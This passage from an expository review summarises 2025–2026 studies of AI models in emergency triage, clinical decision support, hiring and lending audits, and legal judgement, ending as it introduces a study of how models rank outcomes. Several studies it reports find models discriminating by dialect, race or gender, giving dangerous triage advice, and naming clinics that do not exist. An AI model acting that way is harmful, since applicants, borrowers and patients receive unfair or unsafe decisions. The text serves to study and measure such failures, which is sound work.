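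The main analysis calculated both the AUCs and the shares of emergencies caught from the same four emergency vignettes. It also left out borderline cases, which makes ranking easier. When those cases were included and counted as emergencies, the AUC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. The study used a wider set of 1,248 case variants, including textbook emergencies and borderline cases, to examine how closely models followed a stated ratio and what they prioritized without one. However, doctors invented all of these cases, and the models' poor calibration is a further weakness. The study gives good evidence that instructions can change a model's decisions, but weaker evidence about how many emergencies any model would catch among real patients.

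### Newer products and real records

More recent tests suggest that AI products now recognise most clear emergencies, though results differ widely between medical fields and systems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six products in August 2026, submitting 50 vignettes to each product three times. The researchers typed each case in Chinese into the product's ordinary web page, without specifying an answer format or adding special instructions. Depending on the product, 93 to 100 per cent of responses to emergencies recommended immediate hospital care. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 25 emergencies. Claude Opus 4.8 missed three of them in at least one of its three attempts.

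A response could get the level of urgency right and still give unsafe advice. Cai and colleagues judged 28 of the 900 responses (3.1 per cent) dangerous, meaning that the advice could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. The products also had much more trouble telling patients who needed an ordinary appointment from those who could stay at home.

Lung problems proved harder. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 assigned too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Grok 4.1 therefore erred about as often as ChatGPT 4.0 did in the test with 37 patients. The cases and scoring differ too much for this to show a lack of progress, but a recent release date clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid dangerous errors.

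*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 visits to a hospital emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale, and the study compared their ratings with the level a physician had assigned at the time. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

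DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.467, and Gemini 2.5 nearly matched it. The two versions of GPT-5 came last, at 0.258 with extended reasoning and 0.176 without, although GPT-5 was a recent model at the time and had strong scores on general benchmarks. The models also predicted whether the patient would need a hospital bed. The faster version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted, while Claude Sonnet 4 identified about three quarters.

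These figures are much lower than the AUCs on the vignettes, partly because the task was harder. The models had to sort patients into five levels using brief notes, while the physicians had seen the patients. The answer key was also just one physician's decision, sometimes made after advice from a senior colleague. Nedos and colleagues did not follow up the patients, so a model that correctly rated someone as more urgent than the physician did was marked wrong. They also do not report how often a second physician agreed with the first, which would have provided a human baseline.

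The researchers excluded unusable answers, which favoured the models because a hospital could not exclude those patients. The excluded responses broke the required format or named clinics that did not exist, and they made up 2.1 per cent of cases for one model and 9.6 per cent for another.

### When doctors and patients use the advice

Models now often do better than doctors on written tasks. Wu and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one by Brodeur and others in *Science* (2026) on physicians' reasoning tasks. However, the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, cautions that most of this research relies on simulated vignettes and structured case narratives. It therefore doesn't establish that the models are safe or effective in real care, where the outcome also depends on the person who reads the model's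 answer and acts on it.

Wu and colleagues tested this step in a randomised study of 101 US physicians. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. The order varied, and the physicians received almost the same instructions as the models.

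Access to AI modestly improved the physicians' plans. Physicians with AI scored below the leading models working alone, mainly because they left out good advice the model had given them. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and some never used it. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's. In this study, the way physicians used the model limited the quality of their plans more than the model's ability did.

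The physicians who used AI had a larger advantage over those who did not, but they chose to use it, so they may have differed in other ways. The scoring also rewards complete plans, which favors a model over a busy doctor typing answers for a study. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice, a tendency called automation bias. Adding everything the model suggested would have worked on these cases, but it would be dangerous with a model that recommends many harmful actions.

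Members of the public have even more trouble using a model's knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain ten written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group using sources of their choice. The models were GPT-4o and two others of its generation. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that gives the model a complete description of the patient can't measure that skill. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably make ChatGPT Health's errors worse, because people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice.

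The largest of these studies in live care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit but left every decision to the clinician. It showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red light with an alert that the clinician had to read before continuing.

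Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error, so a model can do much good without being close to perfect.

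The gain did not depend on using the most capable model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of the tool, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The later version had a larger effect once managers actively encouraged clinicians to use it. Before either version, a simple system of fixed reminders, together with other efforts to improve quality, had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. That system covered only some common conditions, and a language model could check the rest.

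Korom and colleagues include employees of Penda and OpenAI, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The reviewers judged the notes rather than the visits, so a tool that reminds clinicians to record a patient's history could make the notes look better even when the care is the same. This is a particular concern for the largest improvement, a 32 per cent reduction in history-taking errors, and less of a concern for wrong prescriptions.

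The study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Nairobi study had fewer than 40,000 visits in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

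## Whether capability brings fairness and consistency: evidence from hiring and lending

Employers and lenders, like bail courts, seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done, whereas doctors can often agree afterwards on what a patient needed. Researchers who study hiring and lending therefore mostly run narrower tests. They check whether a system's answer changes when they alter something that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and whether it changes when they repeat the same question.

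### How a counterfactual audit works

Researchers used this method to test human employers before language models existed. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names drew about 50 per cent more calls than comparable CVs with typically Black names. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, and reported in 2022 that a typically Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. These figures are the closest thing to a human baseline for hiring audits of AI.

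Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the idea to language models in 2023. They prepared 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer. They then filled in each one with nine ages, five racial groups and three genders, which gives 70 × 9 × 5 × 3 = 9,450 prompts. Instead of looking only at the answer, they measured the probability p that the model gave to "yes", because a small preference often leaves the answer unchanged. They compared people on the scale of log-odds:

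logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

d = logit(p for a woman) − logit(p for a man)

On this scale, a difference of +1.0 raises a 50 per cent chance of a loan to 73 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance to about 98 per cent. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, favoured women and non-binary people over men, and younger people over older ones. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences.

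This kind of audit detects only unequal treatment of people whose files are otherwise identical. A model can pass it by refusing every loan, or while marking applicants down for a career break, even if far more women than men have taken one.

### Larger models and dialect

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported early evidence that larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they showed less open prejudice when a prompt named a race. The researchers gave GPT-4 and several older models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented murder trial, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of these speakers and 22.8 per cent of speakers of standard American English.

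*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Germany, where more than 40 per cent of people speak a regional dialect. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects with standard German translations. A model read both versions of a passage as if different people had written them, invented a short profile of each writer, and then made a decision about them. In one scenario, it sent one writer to a careers fair stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers.

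Each decision scored +1 if it followed the stereotype and −1 if it went against it, so an average of zero means no bias. With dialect text, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on the education scenarios, so it followed the stereotype in more than 95 per cent of its decisions.

The study compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on six stereotypes, making 24 comparisons. When the models saw only the text, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. When the prompt stated that a writer used dialect, the larger model was more biased in 17 of 18 significant comparisons. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, including its prejudices. In a related test, ordinary text with random typing errors usually produced less bias than dialect did, so the models were not simply penalising unusual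 spelling.

This is strong evidence about those four families, but the 22 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, so they are not independent. The scenarios also asked the models to match two writers with two options, so a model with a very slight preference may follow the stereotype almost every time, although the same preference might hardly affect the scores if it rated each applicant separately. Some of the stereotypes do little harm, such as the one that dialect speakers are friendly. The job scenarios are more worrying, because Bui and colleagues cite research showing that dialect speakers in Germany already earn less and do worse in personnel selection.

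### Gaps that shrink or change direction

Size within a model family is only one form of capability, and newer models sometimes show less bias. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on photographs of 1,505 faces, with 69 questions about each person covering hiring, law and health care. GPT-5.2, probably the most capable of the eight, had the smallest gap between demographic groups in the rate of unfavourable answers, at 0.2 percentage points. It also had the lowest rate of biased free-text answers, at 1.8 per cent, against 7.8 to 21.9 per cent for the others.

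However, GPT-5.2 ranked only fourth on the benchmark's soundness measure. An answer is sound if it follows the facts stated in the question, or if it declines to guess when a face doesn't give enough information to answer. GPT-5.2 gave sound answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.8 per cent for Ovis2.5, a much smaller open model. Refusals may explain part of GPT-5.2's lower score, since responses that fit none of the options count as unsound. Qwen3-VL also scored lower than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL (65.8 against 85.7 per cent).

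A system can also treat groups equally and still be dangerous. In 99 per cent of cases, Llama-3.2-Vision assigned people a role or condition that their face could not reveal, so its rate differed less between groups than any other model's. A small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers to health questions about 0.9 per cent of Black people and 0.1 per cent of Asian people, so the rate was nine times as high for Black people. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

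Some newer results show bias against the groups that discrimination has historically favoured. In January 2026, David Rozado reported an experiment in which 22 language models chose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He swapped the names so that each CV appeared under both. The models chose the woman about 57 per cent of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first about 63 per cent of the time, so order mattered more than gender. When the models scored one CV at a time, the difference between men's and women's scores almost disappeared.

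The results may conflict because developers train their models against the biases they expect people to look for. Bui and colleagues note that safety work often concentrates on racism and sexism and overlooks dialect. If that is the reason, general capability does not bias a model in any particular direction, and a bank could not infer from a good result on gender that a model also treats dialect speakers fairly.

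*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 search models that rank freelancers' profiles by how well they match a project, and also found no systematic link between a model's size and its fairness. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, wrote masculine and feminine versions of the same profiles in five languages. Switching the gender hardly affected the rankings in English and Dutch, but in French, Spanish and German, which mark gender in many more words, it often moved a profile by more than 100 places among about 4,000. The table shows the French results for three models of almost the same size.

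| Model | Parameters | Both versions in the top ten, when at least one was | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (large) | 560 million | 14% | −0.96 |
| BGE-m3 | 568 million | 59% | −0.36 |
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 568 million | 74% | −0.04 |

A direction of −1 means every change in rank favoured the masculine version, and 0 means the changes balanced out. The two smaller E5 models were about as one-sided as the large one. Arctic Embed v2 was also the best of the 11 at finding suitable freelancers, so an employer would not have had to give up accuracy to get fairness. But all these models have fewer than 600 million parameters, so the result may not apply to the far larger language models now used to read CVs.

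### Realistic prompts and mortgage applications

Many audits use short, artificial prompts, which may make a model look fairer than it is. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks showed this in 2025 with several commercial and open models that screened CVs. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept bias low. They then kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its website, and a request to accept only the best tenth of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, generally in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

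Karvonen and Marks then found the directions that represented race and gender in the models' internal calculations, and neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent in every case, and usually to below 1 per cent. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access, which excludes most commercial services.

In lending, the bias has run in the opposite direction. In 2024, Donald Bowen and three colleagues took real US mortgage applications, changed the stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant for the same chance of approval. Bias was greatest in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost absent in one version of GPT-4. This is consistent with better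 models being fairer, but the comparison covers only a few models, all several generations old.

Telling the models to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60 per cent. Karvonen and Marks give a reason to distrust such an instruction until someone has tested it in the lender's full prompt, including its lending policy and its target for refusals. A lender that changes the policy or the target would need to repeat the test.

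### The same CV, asked again

An applicant can also lose a job because the system gave a different answer that day. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* using 572 real CVs for 11 jobs. They scored every CV seven times with each of four systems, two language models from OpenAI and two decision models. Each system rated the CVs on the same seven criteria, such as required skills and experience, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The five highest-scoring CVs for each job formed a shortlist. The researchers then compared each run's shortlist with the one based on average scores across all seven runs.

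| System | Type | Shortlist places that changed | AUC | Cost per 1,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 29.6% | 0.647 | $0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 18.3% | 0.636 | $9.65 |
| Jev | Decision model | 2.9% | 0.632 | $0.14 |
| Laya | Decision model | 0% | 0.520 | Runs on the user's computer |

About 16 of the 55 shortlist places changed in a typical run of GPT-6 Luna, 10 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and one or two with Jev. Ties explain part of the difference. The language models had to choose one level for each criterion, so many CVs got the same score, whereas Jev spread its probability over several levels and so distinguished CVs more finely. But GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV also varied more, typically by about four points, compared with half a point for Jev.

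An employer could make a language model's results more consistent by averaging several runs. If the runs vary independently, averaging k of them divides the spread by √k. GPT-6 Luna would need about (4.11 / 0.50)² ≈ 68 runs to match Jev, costing roughly $54 per 1,000 CVs. GPT-6.1 Sol would need about eight runs, costing $77 per 1,000 CVs.

Random variation also makes discrimination hard to measure. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line stating gender, ethnicity or origin, between 24.5 and 50 per cent of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's shortlist dropped out. But nearly 30 per cent of places changed even when nobody had edited anything, so an auditor who ran the test once might mistake random variation for discrimination. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the edits removed 3.7 to 14.8 per cent of the shortlist, less than a repeat run without edits did.

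Neither language model showed a statistically significant difference in scores between demographic groups, while Jev showed several. The largest was 0.37 points out of 100, in favour of candidates whose CVs gave their origin as Africa over those whose CVs gave North America. This doesn't show that Jev is more biased, because a difference of that size could have gone undetected in GPT-6 Luna's scores. With Luna's spread of 4.11 points, the average difference between two versions of 572 CVs has a standard error of at least 4.11 × √2 / √572 ≈ 0.24 points, so the test could miss a true difference of less than about half a point.

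Consistency is worth little without accuracy. Laya gave identical scores in every run, but with an AUC of 0.520 it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. It was also fragile, since adding a single line about the candidate, whatever the group, removed between 11.8 and 23.5 per cent of its shortlist.

A consistent system is not always better for the person it judges, because if it wrongly rejects someone, every employer that uses it will reject that person too. Random variation in decisions is unfair because it treats equally qualified candidates differently, but unlike a consistent bias, it does not single out one group.

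### Audits of decision models

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, and several companies soon offered similar models. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, gave Jev and five open decision models the 9,450 prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had written. Five of the six favoured women over men by a statistically significant margin of 0.05 to 0.10 log-odds. On average, this raised a woman's chance of a favourable answer by at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing the person in the prompt from a man to a woman altered the final answer in 1 to 3.5 per cent of cases. Some of Jev's changes were noise, since 1.4 per cent of its answers also changed when Havinga repeated the same request.

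Software that uses a decision model usually acts on the most probable answer, which can magnify a small preference. If a model gives one answer a probability of 55 per cent in every case, software that always takes the likelier option will choose that answer every time. Havinga found this effect when he asked Cloudflare's Clef Flash who had written a child's sentence that gave no hint of gender. The model gave "girl" an average probability of 59 per cent against "boy", but chose "girl" in 89 per cent of the cases where it chose one of the two.

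Model makers advise customers to act only on confident answers, and this advice would have helped in the decisions about people. Among the pairs of cases where the answer changed with gender, only one pair had two confident answers. The advice worked less well on questions about which of two people fitted a description when the text contained no evidence. Following it removed many unsupported answers, but a larger share of the remaining answers followed a stereotype. For Perplexity's model, that share rose from 81 to 100 per cent, though only 16 answers remained.

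Havinga found no measurements of bias in the documents the makers published with their models. Two makers do warn customers. AutoTrust writes that its model is "Not for high-stakes decisions", and the maker of Kev, a small open model, tells users in its documentation not to let the model make consequential decisions about people without human review. These warnings may protect the maker more than the applicant, because anyone can download the model and ignore the warning. The six models also rated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence against a woman. Their decisions about loans and visas would not have revealed this.

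*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested only Jev, using 125 names and 25,000 responses, and found that race and gender had little effect on the price it suggested for a car. The only statistically significant racial gap appeared when the prompt stated the customer's race. Jev then suggested an average of $12.30 less for Black customers than for white ones, on a scale that covered $2,145.

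Irrelevant facts had a clearer effect. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter after telling it the sum of two dice. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice showed 2 and 6.81 months when they showed 12, about two weeks longer. The effect was much larger among legal professionals in an earlier experiment. Their sentences were 2.53 months longer after a throw of 9 than after a throw of 3, while Jev's were 0.30 months longer.

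Changing the order of the options could matter far more. Asked to choose between two safety programmes, Jev chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6 per cent of responses when it was listed second, and in 65.6 per cent when it was listed first. A buyer who only repeated identical requests would miss this effect.

Language models now resist some of these distractions better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked eight decision models and seven language models to judge which of two written answers was better. They then changed something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same request. The order of the answers biased all eight decision models but none of the five language models from 2026. A false claim that most people preferred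 the worse answer biased five of the decision models and none of the 2026 language models.

"Bias" here mostly means being swayed by presentation. A note giving an author's identity, such as "refugee" or "female", changed no more verdicts than a neutral note saying "software engineer". But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99 to 42 per cent, and tone affected the 2026 language models about as much. If the effect carries over to job applications, a good candidate could lose an interview because of an anxious or effusive covering letter.

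Lukassen and colleagues also compared two decision models with Qwen3.8-27B, the language model both were built on. The language model changed 6 verdicts in 100 because of the false majority, while the decision models changed 26 and 27. The researchers couldn't determine whether the additional training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference. Whatever the cause, buyers can't assume that a decision model has kept the strengths of the model it was built on.

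### Whether price will choose the model

The typical 2026 language model in that study cost 37 times as much per judgement as the typical decision model and took six times as long. In the CV audit, Jev could process 1,000 CVs in about five minutes, while the language models needed two to three hours when handling one CV at a time. Neither language model was significantly better than Jev at ranking suitable candidates. Those results would give an employer little reason to pay for the more capable system.

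The comparison may understate what the better models can do. An AUC of about 0.64 is modest, and disagreement about the right answers may be lowering all three scores, as in the triage tests. A company that wants a shortlist like those in the data can reasonably use this evidence to choose between the systems, but the labels do not measure who would have done the job well.

Price is also a weak reason to choose a less capable model in hiring. Even GPT-6.1 Sol costs about one cent per CV, far less than a minute of a recruiter's time. The pressure to use a cheaper, faster model is greater where an institution makes millions of small decisions, each within a fraction of a second, such as whether to block a card payment. Such an institution may never consider the most capable model, and that model's good results on fairness or resistance to misleading details would then tell us little about how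 the institution treats people. The institution could spend some of the savings on safeguards. For example, asking a decision model the same question with the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the effect of order, and still costs far less than using a language model.

### A field experiment on job interviews

Audits can find faults in a system, but they cannot show whether an employer that uses it hires better people. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel came closer to testing this in a 2025 experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision based on the interview and a standard test.

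Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and 18 per cent more of them started work. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI interviews. The number still employed after 30 days was 17 per cent higher, so the additional recruits were about as likely to stay for a month as the others. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. Applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often after an AI interview as after a human one.

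The transcripts suggest that it worked because the AI drew out more information relevant to the job than human interviewers did. In older research on prediction, people were good at collecting information and formulas were better at combining it, but here the AI collected the information, in a fairly uniform way, and people combined it.

The experiment did not compare a weaker model with a stronger one, so it doesn't show that capability caused the gain. Human interviewers with a strict list of questions might have achieved some of the same gain. The jobs were entry-level posts at one firm, and a short interview can cover most of what matters for such jobs. Recruiters made the final decisions, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if the employer let the same system reject people on its own.

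## Whether models can exercise judgement where rules run out

The hiring audits tested whether a system ignores facts that should not matter. Judges, doctors and caseworkers also need to notice facts that matter but aren't in the rules. Suppose anyone who misses an appointment loses a month's payment under a benefits rule, and a claimant missed hers because an ambulance had just taken her child to hospital. Most people would want the official to waive the penalty.

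Discretion means departing from a rule, or weighing goods that the rule does not rank, for reasons particular to the case. The benefits official departs from a rule. A transplant team has to weigh two goods when it has one kidney and two suitable patients, one sicker and the other likely to live longer with it. A language model can read the claimant's explanation, but it also has to judge how much weight the explanation deserves.

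### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The case came from the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, the model received the facts, the relevant statutes and summaries of earlier decisions, then had to uphold or overturn the lower court's decision.

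The file came in four versions. It portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or conflicted with it. GPT-4o followed precedent, and the portrayal did not affect its decisions. The law students had responded in much the same way. The judges had followed precedent less closely, and sympathy for the defendant had influenced them.

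The experiment included only 31 human judges. If about half of them saw each kind of precedent, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Another AI model, Claude, drafted that summary. Claude also suggested that AI could be valuable in cases where emotion might cloud human judgement, but Posner and Saran added that they doubted there were many. GPT-4o's resistance to instructions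 may not extend to newer models, since GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely in the triage tests.

### Newer models and a car accident

The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and a court in a third state must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an article on a French technology site, describes the design.

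A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard such as "reasonable care" requires judgement. Some participants acted as judges in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others acted as judges in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

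Computertrends gives the share of decisions that followed the law, so defined.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

On this test, greater capability made models more rule-bound, but it probably did not remove any flexibility they had before. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and the answers from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout more likely reflect confusion than mercy. GPT-4o, an older model, had already been strict in the war-crimes case.

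The judges' 52 per cent is harder to interpret. In two of the eight versions of the case, every judge followed the law. Judges followed Wyoming's rule somewhat more often than South Dakota's standard, but the difference could be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann also acknowledge a flaw in the design. The rule always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard to the shared home state, so a judge who preferred the law of one of those places would appear less bound by one type of doctrine. Sympathy made no detectable difference to the judges or GPT-5, so the effect seen in the war-crimes case did not reappear.

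Posner and Saran caution that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the freedom the standard allows to avoid an unjust result. But University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that judges in this experiment occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. The 52 per cent therefore reflects an unknown mixture of discretion and error.

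### A virtue or a failure of mercy

People who want judges to follow rules strictly can welcome GPT-5's record. Citizens can plan around a rule only if courts apply it predictably, and elected legislators can change a rule that produces bad results. Mercy also tends to go to defendants whom a judge finds likeable, or who can afford a lawyer who can make them seem so. Some variation between judges is unrelated to mercy. Wills, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, cites research showing that even the order of the evidence can influence legal professionals.

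Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. They think experienced judges depart from rules because rules sometimes produce bad decisions, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His comparison depends on the assumption that judges decide better because of their experience, which neither experiment tested. Experience might make judges more confident but not wiser.

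The dispute depends partly on how well judges choose their exceptions. In an invented example, 1,000 people break a rule and 50 of them deserve an exception. A strict system grants none, so it makes 50 errors, all too harsh. Judges grant 40 of the 50 deserved exceptions but also excuse 100 people who don't deserve it, so they make 110 errors, 10 too harsh and 100 too lenient. The strict system is more accurate, but if a harsh error is x times as bad as a lenient one, it does 50x of harm and the judges do 10x + 100, so the judges do less harm when x is above 2.5. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that x is ten. If the judges granted only 5 of the 50 deserved exceptions and the same 100 undeserved ones, x would have to exceed 20 for them to do less harm than the strict system.

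Posner suggests that better models may remain strict because models learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of applying the law, whatever their actual reasons. A stronger model trained on those opinions would learn to reason this way more thoroughly. However, models are also trained on legal scholarship, journalism and fiction, which often describe how and why judges bend rules. A model may therefore be able to explain why a judge would show mercy and still treat doing so as improper, perhaps because its developers trained it to respect the law. In that case, different training could change its behaviour without making it more capable.

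For close calls, Posner wants a human to decide even if nothing favours one answer over the other, so that other people can dispute the result. Like the demand for a right to a human decision, this preference would remain however accurate models became.

### What counts as reasonable

Rules also run out when the law uses a vague word. Posner mentioned a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the idea that putting such questions to a model makes judging more objective. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that legitimate legal interpretation takes more than producing words, and that supporters of using models have not yet explained what else a model would contribute.

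Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people recruited online. They asked for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. They asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

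The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers but varied less. Almost all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, treating a standard as if it were a rule. The models also tended to give governments and companies more leeway than people did.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
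| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have found such answers in their training data, but for some questions the models may have done so. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. A model that repeats a legal figure is not necessarily biased towards the government, but it is not judging for itself what is reasonable, and it would be a poor check on an unreasonable law.

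Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other respondents. On most questions, though, respondents' own answers showed no clear demographic gap.

The study tested the models' default answers more than their judgement. Its questions gave almost no details, and the models had to reply with a bare number, so they could not answer that it depended on the circumstances. A model whose default answer is 24 hours' notice might accept none for a burst pipe. The main results pool models from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show whether stronger models judge differently. The team plans to track how models' answers change over time, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

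### How models rank lives

When no rule ranks the competing goods in a decision, the result depends on the priorities of whoever makes it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the priorities of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

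They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The more accurately the fitted numbers predict other choices by the same model, the more coherent its preferences are.

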